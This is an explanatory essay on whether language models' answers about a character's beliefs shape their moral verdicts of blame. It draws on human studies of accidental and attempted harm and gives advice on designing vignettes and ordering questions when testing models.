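# Whether language models' theory-of-mind answers carry over into their moral verdicts

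## What it means for a verdict to use a belief

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use them to explain, predict or judge what they do. Since 2023, many researchers have tested large language models for this ability, mostly by asking what a character in a short story believes. Other researchers have asked the same models for moral judgments. When people judge a harmful act, how much they blame the person who did it depends heavily on whether that person knew it would do harm. This may not hold for a language model, which can answer both kinds of question well without using its answer about the belief to reach its moral judgment.

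Take a cook, Mara, who serves a guest a bowl of mussels. In two versions of the story she thinks the mussels are fresh. In two others she thinks they have gone off and serves them anyway. Either way the guest may go home well or fall ill, which makes four versions:

| | Guest stays well | Guest falls ill |
|---|---|---|
| Mara thinks the mussels are fresh | No harm | Accidental harm |
| Mara thinks the mussels are spoiled | Attempted harm | Intentional harm |

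*The neural basis of the interaction between theory of mind and moral judgment* (Young, Cushman and colleagues, 2007) used this belief-by-outcome design to study how people combine what an agent believed with what happened. *Moral reasoning* (Tsoi and Young, 2018) illustrates it with Grace, who puts a powder in her friend's coffee: poison that she takes for sugar (accidental harm), or sugar that she takes for poison (attempted harm). These two cases are the most informative, because someone who looked only at the belief and someone who looked only at the outcome would judge them differently. In the other two versions, both would reach the same verdict.

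When a language model answers "Did Mara think the mussels were safe to eat?", it makes an attribution, a direct answer about a mental state. When it answers "How much blame does Mara deserve, from 1 to 7?", it gives a moral verdict. Verdicts can also concern wrongness, permissibility, punishment, character or reasonableness, and *Mental states* (Kupfer and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that people weigh mental states differently in each. Tsoi and Young report that the outcome matters to people when they judge punishment but not when they judge wrongness. When adults judge permissibility, they weigh the belief more heavily than the outcome and find attempted harm less permissible than accidental harm. *Temporal Dynamics of the Integration of Intention and Outcome* describes the same ordering for blame.

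### How well models do on belief questions

The standard test of belief attribution is the false-belief task, in which a character believes something the reader knows to be untrue. In the original version, from 1983, Maxi sees chocolate go into one cupboard and leaves, and his mother moves it to another while he is out. The child is asked where Maxi will look when he comes back, and a child who reports where the chocolate is now will get this wrong. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the original study none of the 3- to 4-year-olds pointed to the right cupboard, while 57% of the 4- to 6-year-olds and 86% of the 6- to 9-year-olds did.

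The strongest models now do well on such stories. In an experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 put close to 100% probability on the container where the character would wrongly look, at every reasoning-effort setting. The older GPT-4o reached 43% in one condition and about 77% in others. Smaller models do worse. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and measured the probability each gave to the two possible endings of a sentence like "John thinks the book is in the ...". Only 14 models reliably shifted their probabilities with what the character had seen. The best model got 74.5% right, against about 82.7% for people, and accuracy rose with model size.

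Models that score well on theory-of-mind tests can still fail when a detail of the story changes. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) recounts how GPT-3.5 handled a story about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" but failed to adjust when the experimenter, Tomer Ullman, made the bag transparent. Later work traced many of these errors to the physics of the story (a transparent bag lets you see inside) and removed them by explaining it in the prompt. A wrong attribution may therefore have little to do with how the model reasons about beliefs. On a story as simple as Mara's, a current frontier model will usually attribute the right belief, but it is uncertain whether its moral verdict then uses that belief.

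### Why a belief bears on blame

A verdict can use a belief properly only if there is some account of the belief's role in judgment. *A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) offers such an account for people, called the path model. In this model, the judge first notices that an event violated a norm, then decides whether an agent caused it. If no agent did, the judge may feel anger or sadness but has nobody to blame. If an agent did, the judge decides whether the agent acted intentionally. For an intentional act, the judge weighs the agent's reasons. A belief that one is under threat can justify hurting someone, while a wish for revenge makes the act worse. For an unintentional act, the judge considers whether the agent had a duty to prevent the event and the capacity to prevent it, which includes the capacity to foresee it.

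Mara's belief enters this scheme in several places. It helps determine whether she made her guest ill intentionally. If she thought the mussels were spoiled, the belief also bears on her reasons for serving them. If she thought they were fresh, the judge follows the other branch and considers what she could have known. A cook has a duty to check. If the mussels came in that morning, properly chilled and with no smell, she could hardly have foreseen the illness, and blame should be low. If the tub had stood open by the stove since Sunday, she was negligent and deserves a fair amount of blame for believing, however sincerely, that the food was safe.

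This makes verdicts on accidental harm hard to interpret. Young (2011) notes that Grace, who poisons her friend by mistake, differs from a lucky counterpart in both the bad outcome and the false belief, and either might explain why people judge her more harshly. So when a model blames Mara for an accident, its verdict may still use her belief, by treating it as careless. Verdicts on attempted harm are easier to interpret. Nobody fell ill, so any blame has to come from what she thought she was doing, or at least from the words the story uses to describe it.

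Malle and colleagues also explain why blame in particular should depend on mental states. Unlike a judgment that an act is wrong, blame is directed at a person and has to be justified. People will accept "it's just wrong" without further argument, but they expect someone who says "He deserves blame" to explain why. What the agent knew is among the most common reasons for blame.

The path model is a theory about people. When it was published, most of the evidence concerned one component at a time, and the first tests of the whole model came from the laboratory that proposed it. Rival theories hold that people check all the criteria at once. A language model need not follow either procedure, but the path model is still useful here because it lists what an experimenter must hold fixed (who caused the harm, what duty they had, what they could have foreseen) before a change in blame can count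 as an effect of the belief.

### Four possibilities

A model's attribution carries over into its verdict if, within that model and on the same story, the verdict changes as the attribution changes, with the other facts held fixed. The attribution must be the model's own. Experiments on people sometimes take the same approach. In *Which Matters More*, participants rated a character's intention as well as her blameworthiness, and the analysis used their intention ratings, not only the version of the story they had read, to predict their blame.

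Consider the accidental-harm version in which Mara had every reason to trust the mussels. The fitting verdict is mild. A model can do one of four things with it:

- (a) It gets the belief wrong and judges accordingly. It answers that Mara knew the mussels were off, and it blames her heavily.
- (b) It gets the belief right and ignores it. It answers that she thought they were fresh, and blames her as heavily as if she had known.
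- (c) It gets the belief right and uses it. It blames her mildly because she thought they were fresh, and would blame her heavily if it took her to have known.
- (d) It reaches the fitting verdict by another route. The mild blame comes from something other than the attribution, for example a phrase like "by mistake", or a resemblance to stories in the training data.

A model could identify a character's belief correctly and then ignore it, as in (b). Young children who pass the false-belief task still tend to blame people for accidents, and the SimpleToM benchmark found models that correctly identified a character as unaware of a problem but still called her behaviour unreasonable. Similar gaps appear outside morality. van Duijn and colleagues describe GPT-4 playing a repeated game in which two players do best by taking turns at getting their preferred option. GPT-4 could predict the turn-taking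 when asked, but kept choosing its own preferred option. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) reports a similar gap in 16 vision-language models, which process images as well as text. Instructing them to reason about others' minds to a set depth did not reliably produce a matching change in how they acted. Neither experiment asked for a verdict, so they make (b) plausible for blame but don't demonstrate it.

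*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) illustrates the other route in (d) with the mirror test. An animal or child with a red dot on its forehead passes the test by reaching for its own forehead instead of the reflection. An engineer could build a robot with a single rule, to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its sensors register a red dot. The robot would pass, but that would not show that it recognises itself or that the test is worthless for children. With moral stories, the shortcut may be in the training data. The story of Grace's coffee has been in print since 2007, and *Means to an end* used a version of it again with new participants. A model trained on much of the internet has very probably encountered the story along with the verdicts people usually give.

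### Why two separate scores cannot decide

Suppose a tester runs 100 stories and reports that a model got 80 attributions right and gave 80 fitting verdicts. That sounds like a model whose verdicts rest on its beliefs. But here are two invented models, each with exactly those scores:

| Number of stories | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Belief right, verdict fitting | 80 | 60 |
| Belief right, verdict unfitting | 0 | 20 |
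| Belief wrong, verdict fitting | 0 | 20 |
| Belief wrong, verdict unfitting | 20 | 0 |
| Score on beliefs | 80 | 80 |
| Score on verdicts | 80 | 80 |

Model 1's verdicts fit its attributions in every story, including the 20 where the attribution is wrong. Model 2's verdicts conflict with its attributions in 40 of 100 stories. In general, if a model answers a share *p* of the belief questions correctly and gives a verdict that fits the character's actual belief in a share *q* of the stories, the share in which it does both is between *p* + *q* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of *p* and *q*. If *p* and *q* are both 80%, the range is 60% to 80%, and we can only tell where a model falls in it by comparing its attribution and verdict in each story.

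As models improve, the range narrows, but a different problem arises. A model with perfect scores on both questions has every story in the top row, which includes both (c) and (d). The model may have used the belief, or it may have responded to the words "by mistake" in every story. Counting correct answers can't distinguish these two cases, so researchers have to change the attribution and see whether the verdict changes.

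The bottom row is ambiguous too. It looks like (a), a wrong belief carried through to the verdict, but the verdict may instead have shaped the belief attribution. Kupfer and colleagues call one form of this "backwards inference", in which people reason from a bad outcome to a bad state of mind. Tsoi and Young describe an experiment in which people played an investment game and then read about harmful things the other players had supposedly done, with no mention of intent. They judged the same acts more blameworthy and more intentional when unfair players had done them than when fair players had. *Pervasive Impact* discusses cases where a moral judgment seems to shape the attribution of intention. A language model could similarly reason that the guest is in hospital, so Mara is to blame, so she must have known. Its attribution and verdict would then agree even though it had not used the attribution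 to reach the verdict.

### Agreement within a model and agreement with people

Most tests of theory of mind and of moral judgment compare a model's answers with people's. Carry-over concerns how a model's answers fit one another, and a model can have either kind of agreement without the other.

*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can look humanlike on a task even though its answers don't fit together. GPT-4o read about a character standing by a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each container held apples, oranges or both, and the character had beliefs about the contents and liked or disliked each fruit. Asked which container the character would open, across all 243 combinations of contents, beliefs and tastes, GPT-4o gave predictions closest to those of a humanlike model that takes account of beliefs,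 desires and effort. The researchers then gave it a logically identical puzzle about choosing between two film screenings, with genres in place of fruit and waiting time in place of walking distance. Its action predictions in the two settings correlated at only 0.48, where 1 would be perfect. The correlation was 0.78 for inferences about beliefs and 0.18 for inferences about desires. GPT-4o's predictions of what the character would do also fitted poorly with the mental states it inferred from the character's actions. Because the study tested a 2024 model and involved no moral verdicts, it is weak evidence about how current systems judge blame. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) cites a related argument, made by Bortoletto and colleagues in 2025, that theory-of-mind benchmarks assume a self-consistency that language models lack.

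A model's verdicts can also seem poor even when they follow from the beliefs it attributes. Suppose a model assumes that every trained cook knows the state of her ingredients. Given the accidental-harm version, in which Mara had every reason to trust the mussels, it answers that she knew they were off and blames her heavily. When told firmly that she did not know, it accepts this and blames her mildly. People would find the heavy blame too harsh, and a benchmark based on human ratings would score it as poor moral judgment. But the error is in the model's assumption about what cooks know, and training it on better verdicts would target its moral judgment instead.

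## People who pass belief tests but give beliefs little weight in blame

By about age five, most children can say what a mistaken character believes, but for some years afterwards many still judge honest mistakes harshly. Some autistic adults show a similar pattern, and researchers have shifted other adults' judgments by stimulating the brain. So a person can correctly identify what someone believes and still give a verdict that seems to ignore it. Psychologists disagree about why, and much the same explanations are possible for a language model that shows this gap.

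### Children who know what the character thought

Killen, Mulvey and colleagues (2011), in *The accidental transgressor*, told children aged 3 to 8 about a boy who helps his teacher clear the tables and throws away a paper bag, not knowing that another child's cupcake is inside. The researchers asked what the boy believed was in the bag and whether he thought he was doing something all right. In a second experiment, with 46 children, they also asked about punishment. Children who got the belief wrong were more likely to say that he meant badly and to favour punishing him. But most five-year-olds got the belief right and still rated his intentions as neutral. Children didn't commonly rate them as good until age seven or eight.

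Ochoa, Rodini and Moses (2022) came closer to a paired test in *False Belief Understanding and Moral Judgment in Young Children* by asking children about belief, intention and punishment in the same story. Bobby finds a kitten in one container and a skunk in another, and says he wants to make Jacob happy (or, in other versions, upset). While he is away, the animals swap places, so he gives Jacob the wrong one. The 64 children, aged four or five, said what Bobby thought was in the container, whether he was being mean, nice or just okay, and whether he should get a time-out, a treat or nothing.

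Five-year-olds who got the belief right rated the well-meaning Bobby as nicer than the malicious one. Four-year-olds who got it right did not reliably make this distinction, and Bobby's intention did not reliably affect punishment or reward at either age. When Bobby had watched the swap and knew what he was handing over, all the children punished and rewarded sensibly. This shows that they understood the punishment question, but not that they used his intention, because a child who looked only at the outcome would have given the same answers in those versions.

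In a second study, with 109 children and 42 adults, Ochoa and colleagues simplified the story to use a single box. This time, the four-year-olds who got the belief right could also tell the good intention from the bad one, but punishment judgments did not improve. The researchers counted any defensible answer as correct, and "nothing" always qualified. Among children who had answered both belief questions correctly, 53% of the four-year-olds and 48% of the five-year-olds gave correct punishments or rewards on both stories, compared with 52% of children who had missed at least one belief question. Adults almost always answered correctly. With only about 15 children of each age per condition, the study could have missed a modest effect, but the percentages show little sign of one.

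The age at which children start to judge by intention depends a good deal on the story. Ochoa and colleagues note that even three-year-olds can use intent when the outcome is unknown or the same in every version. This may be why later papers describe an early study by Baird and Astington (2004) differently. *Impaired theory of mind for moral judgment in high-functioning autism* (Moran, Young and colleagues, 2011) cites it for the finding that four-year-olds think it naughtier to misdirect a lost traveller by accident than to try to mislead him and fail. *The Development of Intention-Based Morality* (Nobes, Panagiotaki and Engelhardt, 2017) lists it among studies in which young children judge mainly by intention.

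### Autistic adults

Moran and colleagues gave 13 autistic adults, whose average IQ was 120, a set of false-belief stories and 24 moral stories in the belief-by-outcome design. The autistic adults did about as well on the false-belief stories as 13 non-autistic adults. They also rated how permissible each act in the moral stories was, from 1 (completely forbidden) to 7 (completely permissible), as did a comparison group of 15 other adults. When the agent's belief was innocent, the autistic group's ratings averaged 4.6 and the comparison group's averaged 5.5. This difference came from the accidental-harm stories, where the reported statistics imply a gap of about 1.1 standard deviations, though with groups this small the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.9. The groups did not differ reliably on the other three versions of the stories.

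The comparison group judged attempted harm clearly less permissible than accidental harm. The autistic group did not reliably judge the two differently, but that group had only 13 people, too few to show that they saw no difference.

The experiment is incomplete evidence about carry-over because its belief questions and moral questions came from different stories. The autistic participants' good scores on the belief questions don't show what they thought the agents in the moral stories believed. They may have understood those beliefs and given them little weight, or they may have misunderstood them. The autistic group condemned attempted harm about as strongly as the comparison group did, which favours the first explanation, since this would be hard to do without noticing the agent's harmful belief. Other work favours the second. *Mental State Understanding and Moral Judgment in Children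 with Autistic Spectrum Disorder* (Margoni and Surian, 2016) reviews a study in which autistic adults rated accidental harm as both more punishable and more intentional than other adults did. Their harsher verdicts may have followed from seeing the harm as more intentional. Results for autistic children are also mixed. They judged deliberate harm more harshly than accidental harm in one study, but not in another of children aged 4 to 14.

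*Increased moral condemnation of accidental harm in institutionalized adolescents* (Baez, Herrera and colleagues, 2018) has the same problem. It compared 35 adolescents living in institutions with 22 living with their families on a similar moral task. The institutionalised group judged accidental harm less permissible, and group membership accounted for roughly a quarter of the variance in those ratings. But the institutionalised adolescents were also worse at reading mental states from photographs of eyes and at telling accidents from deliberate acts, so weaker theory of mind may explain their verdicts.

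### Brain stimulation

The right temporoparietal junction, a region above and behind the right ear, is active when people think about what others believe. *Innocent intentions* (Young and Saxe, 2009) found that people with more activity there assigned less blame for accidents. This correlation doesn't show that the activity causes the leniency, so in 2010 Young and colleagues disrupted the region with magnetic pulses. According to Moran and colleagues' summary, this disrupted people's use of mental states in moral judgment.

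Later experiments, some using a weak electric current instead, have agreed only in part. In *Modulation of Neural Activity in the Temporoparietal Junction*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned participants to one of three treatments. According to the review *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, running the current one way between the left and right junctions reduced blame for attempted harm, and running it the other way increased blame for harm that succeeded. In *Cathodal Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on the Right Temporo-Parietal Junction*, Leloup, Dongo Miletich and colleagues (2016) point out that stimulation sometimes mainly affects judgments of attempted harm and sometimes those of accidental harm. They suggest the region may contribute to moral judgment in more than one way.

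These experiments support a causal link between the region and the weight people give to beliefs. They are weaker evidence that attributing a belief and using it are separate abilities, because stimulation that made someone less sure what the agent believed would also reduce the weight of that belief in the verdict.

Damage to a different region, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, leads to the opposite error. Moran and colleagues report that patients with this damage judged failed attempts to harm as permissible in the same stories given to the autistic adults. They seemed to register the harmful intention but not to react to it emotionally. People can therefore give too little weight to a guilty belief as well as to an innocent one, and a test that uses only accidents would miss the first error.

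### The judge may not retrieve the belief

One explanation for the gap is that people can work out someone's belief when asked, but don't do so when judging blame. The best evidence comes from Proft and Rakoczy (2019), *The ontogeny of intent-based normative judgments*. In one of their stories, blue fertiliser kills Grandma's flowers. Lisa uses it on purpose, Kathrin trips and knocks it off the shelf, and Maja pours it out believing it is the right, yellow kind. Adults and children aged 5 and 7 rated how wrong each act was, how mean the character was and how much punishment she deserved. Proft and Rakoczy added the three ratings into a score from 0 to 9.

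Adults excused Maja about as much as Kathrin, but the children excused Kathrin more. Among the five-year-olds, the average gap between a deliberate culprit and a mistaken one was only 0.67 points, not reliably different from zero. Proft and Rakoczy attribute the children's pattern to the number of steps each judgement takes. Kathrin plainly did not mean to do it, and a child can use that directly when judging blame. Maja poured the fertiliser deliberately, so a child must first infer from her false belief that she did not mean to harm the flowers, and then conclude that she is less to blame.

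To test this, they asked another group of five-year-olds "Did Maja intentionally do that?" before asking for the verdict. These children excused mistakes about as much as accidents. The question seems to have prompted them to use a belief they already understood, but some of the improvement may have come from the experimenter, who corrected wrong answers by telling the child that Maja didn't know what was in the box. In a separate experiment without corrections, five-year-olds said about a third of the time that the mistaken character had acted intentionally.

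### The outcome may outweigh the belief

A judge might also have the agent's belief in mind and still give more weight to the harm. *Why (and how) should we study the interplay between emotional arousal...* (Buon, Seara-Cardoso and Viding, 2016) proposes that seeing someone suffer triggers an automatic bad impression of whoever caused it. This impression conflicts with the agent's innocent intention, and the judge needs self-control to give the intention more weight. Attempted harm involves no such conflict, because nobody suffers.

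This would explain why leniency towards accidents comes late. *Priming Children's Use of Intentions in Moral Judgement with Metacognitive Training* (Gvozdic, Moutier and colleagues, 2016) cites evidence that five-year-olds blame attempted harm as readily as older children do, but that children judge accidents leniently only from about eight. There is also some support from an experiment, cited by Nobes and colleagues, in which adults relied more on outcomes when judging under mental load.

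Gvozdic and colleagues tested the idea on 72 children aged 5 to 8, who watched wordless cartoons of a man on a swing hitting a passer-by, either on purpose or because he hadn't seen him. Between two rounds of judging the characters, each child received one of three kinds of training. The first was a neutral control, the second drew attention to what the character had in mind, and the third did the same but also warned children to "not focus too much" on the consequences. Only the third led children to give more weight to intention than to causing the harm.

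If the children had merely failed to think about the man's state of mind, the training that drew attention to it should have been enough. The cartoons, though, required less inference than Maja's story, because the man had his back to the road. The obstacle may be retrieving the belief in Maja's story and the pull of the outcome in the cartoons. The researchers excluded children who failed the training, which removed 15 of 39 in the group that heard the warning but only 2 of 26 in the control group. The remaining children in the warning group may therefore have had unusually good self-control, and the warning came close to telling them which answer the experimenters wanted.

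### The agent may seem negligent

Perhaps the judge takes the agent's belief into account but thinks the agent should have known better. Nobes and colleagues used a story in which Ethan wants to give a friend a puppy. The shopkeeper puts a big spider in the gift box by mistake, and Ethan hands it over without looking inside. Someone who wants to punish Ethan may think he should have checked, and a researcher could easily mistake that verdict for one based on the outcome alone.

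In one experiment, Nobes and colleagues told 75 children and adults four such stories and asked how good or bad each agent was and how much trouble they should be in. In a second experiment, with 99 new participants, they added that the agent had been careful, explained how, and showed a picture of it. The average gap in punishment ratings between attempted and accidental harm, on a scale from 0 to 2, rose from 0.58 to 0.78, but the change was not statistically significant (p = .107). Ratings of how good or bad the agent was hardly changed. The added information affected all ages about equally, so presumed negligence doesn't explain why younger children are harsher than older ones.

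Many children did not accept what the experimenters told them, which weakened the test. When asked moments after hearing that the agents were careful, four- to six-year-olds answered about a third of the time that the agents had been careless. The experimenters corrected these answers, but the children may not have been convinced. Judgments of negligence could also explain some of the results with autistic adults. Moran and colleagues concede that one could question whether it is reasonable to take white powder for sugar in an unfamiliar chemical factory, as in their stories. A participant with stricter standards of care would find the accident less permissible even while giving full weight to the agent's false belief.

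### The judge may misread the question

Two well-known studies found that even adults rated well-meant accidents as bad. Participants were asked whether the act was acceptable, with questions such as "Is it okay for Kevin to give Rob a puppy?" Nobes and colleagues repeated the studies in 2016 and got the same result. When they changed the question to "Is Kevin good, bad or just okay?", older children and adults judged almost entirely by intention. These participants had already been able to use intention, but had taken the original question to be about something else.

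The word "punish" can also be misread. A child may assume that the parents see only the broken cup or the frightened friend, and say what those parents would do. In the experiment with careful agents, Nobes and colleagues followed up the 85 punishment answers based on outcome by asking what the parents should do if they found out what the agent had been trying to do. In 65 cases, the new answer was based on intention. The follow-up question also reminds people of the intention, so it can't show whether the answers changed because of the reminder or because the parents would now know the intention.

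Some apparent neglect of intention was poor memory of the story. In the first of the two experiments, when four- and five-year-olds had punished by outcome, about a quarter of their answers to a later question about the agent's intention were wrong. In those cases, their verdicts may have matched what they thought had happened. Of these factors, the wording of the question had the largest effect. But even with a clearer question, a reminder of the intention and an assurance of care, the youngest children still relied on outcomes more than adults did, and nobody has fully explained why.

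### What each explanation predicts for a model

A language model may produce the same pattern for reasons unrelated to a child's memory or self-control. The four explanations are still useful because each suggests a change to the test that should alter the verdict if something like it is true of the model. In the version where the cook, Mara, had every reason to trust the mussels and her guest fell ill, a model showing this pattern says she thought they were fresh but still blames her heavily.

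| Possible explanation | Change to the test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not retrieve the belief | Ask what Mara thought before asking about blame | Blame falls |
| The outcome outweighs the belief | Vary how ill the guest becomes | Blame rises and falls with the illness |
| Mara seems negligent | Add that she checked the mussels, and how | Blame falls |
| The model misreads the question | Ask about Mara herself instead of the act | The verdict changes but the attribution does not |

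None of these results is decisive alone. Asking about the belief first might also help a model that had retrieved the belief but given it too little weight, because the question draws attention to it. Proft and Rakoczy corrected wrong answers, but the tester should not, since the model would then be judging with a belief that someone else had supplied. Blame that rises with the severity of the illness could also reflect a judgment of negligence, if the model takes a worse illness as a sign that Mara was less careful. Asking how careful she was at each level of severity would help to separate these explanations. It would also show whether the model accepts the statement that she checked, which many of the children did not.

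Attempted harm also helps distinguish the explanations. In that version of Mara's story, a model that doesn't retrieve her belief that the mussels are spoiled has little reason to blame her. A model that retrieves it but lets bad outcomes outweigh it should blame her heavily, because there is no bad outcome. If a model judges both the accident and the failed attempt harshly, as the autistic adults did, then failure to retrieve beliefs is a poor general explanation, and the tester should look first at the weight of the outcome, at negligence and at the wording of the question.

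## Writing the vignettes and asking the two questions

A tester needs many versions of each story. Building them from interchangeable sentences is easiest, because two versions can then differ in a single fact. Cushman (2008) wrote stories for human participants this way in *Crime and punishment*. In one, Jenny and a partner weld metal in a sculpture class. Three sentences establish whether Jenny wants to burn her partner's hand, whether she thinks the heat will travel down the metal and burn it, and whether it does. Each sentence has two options, so the story has eight versions.

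### What to vary

Each vignette needs a separate sentence about what the agent wants, because desire is easily confounded with belief. If every agent who expects harm also wants it, a model that responds only to malice will seem to be using beliefs. In Cushman's example, feeding a guest a cake you believe is poisonous is wrong even if you wish the guest no harm. But if you only hope the cake is poisonous and don't believe it is at all, Cushman suggests you have done nothing wrong.

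The story should also say how careful the agent was, because presumed negligence can raise blame for an accident. At least one accidental-harm version should have a careful agent, and at least one should have a careless agent. Versions that compare an innocent belief with a harmful one should use the same sentence about care.

Some test sets, such as SimpleToM, contain only agents who are unaware of the problem. On such a set, a model can get everything right without understanding any of the stories, by always answering "she didn't know" and always judging mildly. And because the correct answer about what the agent knows never changes, the tester can't see whether the verdict would change with it. If half the agents are aware and half are not, the same fixed answers score only 50% on each question.

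The answer labels need balancing too. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) re-examined an earlier study of whom language models would spare in a car accident. That study had distributed the victims' characteristics unevenly between the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2", so a model that favoured one label could appear to favour one kind of person. With a balanced set, some models no longer showed significant preferences on several characteristics.

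### Stated or implied beliefs

Cushman's stories state the belief outright ("Jenny thinks that ..."), which leaves little room for error in the attribution. If a model ignores the belief in its verdict, it probably hasn't misunderstood the story. The drawback is that the model can answer the attribution question by finding a sentence and repeating it. It may also base its verdict on the phrase "does not think" without working out what the phrase means for Jenny.

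An implied belief avoids this. In the story, the metal might have a thick wooden handle, or Jenny might have just watched another student burn a hand, and the model has to infer what she expects. This is closer to ordinary life, where signs of what someone was thinking are often subtle, as Kupfer and colleagues point out. It also produces more wrong attributions, which are useful because they show whether the verdict follows the model's own answer or the belief the tester had in mind. But implied beliefs add new facts to the story, and a wooden handle may also make Jenny seem careful. It is therefore better to start with stated beliefs and then build a second set with implied beliefs from the same stories.

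### New or published stories

Published stories come with human ratings, but both the stories and the ratings may be in a model's training data, as with Grace's coffee. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four widely used psychological questionnaires and found that the models could recall the questions and score answers to them.

In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) showed that a model's moral ratings can stay almost the same when a few changed words greatly alter a description's meaning. They altered 30 published descriptions of behaviour in this way. In one, a person cuts off a local elder's beard "to shame him", which they changed to "to shave him". On a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), people's average rating rose from −2.9 to 0.5,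 while GPT-4o-mini's rose only from −3.9 to −3.8. Across all 30, ratings of the original and altered descriptions correlated at 0.54 for people, 0.80 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.99 for GPT-4o-mini. These are older models, and current ones may be better at picking up such changes. But the versions of a belief vignette also differ by only a few words, so a model that misses those differences will seem to ignore beliefs.

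New stories are safer than published ones, which the model may have memorised. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) based 12 moral scenarios on an unpublished collection and removed morally loaded language that might suggest an answer. In a belief vignette, that means leaving out words such as "accidentally" and "carelessly". A tester who also wants to compare the model with people can add some published stories and analyse them separately. If verdicts follow beliefs in the published stories but not in the new ones, the model is probably relying on memory.

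### Which verdict to ask for

Cushman asked separate groups of people about wrongness, permissibility, blame and punishment, using the same stories. The table shows how much of the variation in ratings between versions of a story came from each factor.

| Question | Belief | Desire | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was Jenny's behaviour? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible or forbidden? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
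| How much blame does Jenny deserve? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much should Jenny be punished? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

Cushman explains the difference by proposing that people use two processes at once when they judge. In one, they start from the action and consider what the agent believed and wanted. In the other, they start from the harm and look for whoever caused it. Judgments of wrongness and permissibility rely mainly on the first process, while judgments of blame and punishment draw on both.

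A further experiment supports this. In one story, Jenny tries to burn her partner, who lets go in time but then picks up a different piece of hot metal and is hurt anyway. People blamed Jenny markedly less in stories like this than when nobody was hurt, although her beliefs and desires were the same. They rated her action only slightly less wrong. This makes sense if the injury prompts people to look for its cause, and they find that Jenny didn't cause it.

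Presumed negligence explains part of the outcome's effect on blame, but Kupfer and colleagues note that some direct effect remains, especially on punishment. They add that inferring a bad state of mind from a bad outcome doesn't easily explain why the outcome affects blame but has little effect on judgments of wrongness.

The choice of question therefore changes what counts as a failure. Suppose a model rates a careful agent 1 out of 7 when nothing happens and 3 when someone gets hurt. People's blame ratings shift in roughly this way. The same shift in wrongness ratings would be unusual and would suggest that the model gives the outcome too much weight. Asking about wrongness is the cleaner test of whether a model uses beliefs at all, but a tester who wants to know about blame still has to ask about blame. It is best to ask both questions, in separate conversations, and never to average the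 ratings.

"Blame" can also refer only to causation, as when we blame the rain for a cancelled picnic. A model's high rating for Jenny might reflect only that she caused the burn, not that she did anything bad. Cushman doubts that this explains the human results, because "punish" has no such causal sense and still produced a similar pattern. Adding a punishment question allows the same check on a model.

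The moral question should ask for a judgment, not advice. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) asked GPT-4o about the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever kills one person to save several. When asked "Should I pull the lever?", the model answered "yes" only 14% of the time, and most of its other answers were refusals or unclear. When asked "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?", it answered "yes" 99% of the time. Discarding the refusals and unclear answers would have hidden the main effect of the wording, so they should be counted and reported.

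### The order of the two questions

*QSTN* (2025), a software framework for giving questionnaires to language models, offers three arrangements: a new conversation for each question, one question after another in the same conversation, and all the questions answered in one reply. The second arrangement allows two questions to be asked in either order, so there are four options.

The best baseline is to ask the two questions in separate conversations, so that neither answer can influence the other. If the belief attribution and the moral verdict still change together across versions of a story, that is fairly good evidence that both depend on the same reading of it. However, this arrangement can't show whether the model would have used the character's belief in its verdict if something had drawn its attention to that belief.

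**Attribution first** can show that, much as asking five-year-olds about Maja's intention did. But an earlier answer can also affect a later one for reasons unrelated to its content. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) inserted "yes" or "no" as the model's answer to a question such as "Is chess a sport?", then asked a different question about chess. Changing the first answer shifted the probability of a second "yes" by an average of 0.06 to 0.22 in 21 of 22 open-weight models, and by 0.71 in the remaining one.

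The direction of the shift also varied. In one model, a first "yes" made a second "yes" more likely for 12% of question pairs when the instructions described a survey respondent, but for 81% when they described a helpful assistant. Armstrong did not test moral stories or answers the models had written themselves. Researchers can still easily reduce the risk by asking "Did she think it would burn him?" half the time and "Did she think it was safe?" the other half, so that the same belief calls for a "no" to one question and a "yes" to the other.

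**Verdict first** tests whether the verdict influences the attribution. It probably does if the answer that Jenny expected the burn is more common after a verdict of blame than in a separate conversation.

**Asking for both answers in one reply** needs fewer queries and resembles how people often use these systems, but it makes the two answers hardest to separate. Question order can also have a large effect. In *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), Google's Gemini answered a 36-item media survey in one reply while playing more than a thousand people. Up to 14% of these simulated people changed their answer to a given item when the researchers repeated the survey in the same order, compared with up to 32% when they shuffled the items.

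### How stable verdicts are

A difference in verdict between two versions of a story means little if the verdict would have changed anyway. The largest recent set of measurements comes from *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026). Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave four models 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The models chose among verdicts such as "self at fault" and "no one at fault". They then changed how the conflicts were presented, but not the conflicts themselves.

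| Change | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|
| Removing, adding or altering a trivial detail | 7.5% |
| Retelling the story from another point of view | 24.3% |
| Asking for the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Moving the instructions to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| Giving no instructions or fixed choice of verdicts | 55.0% |

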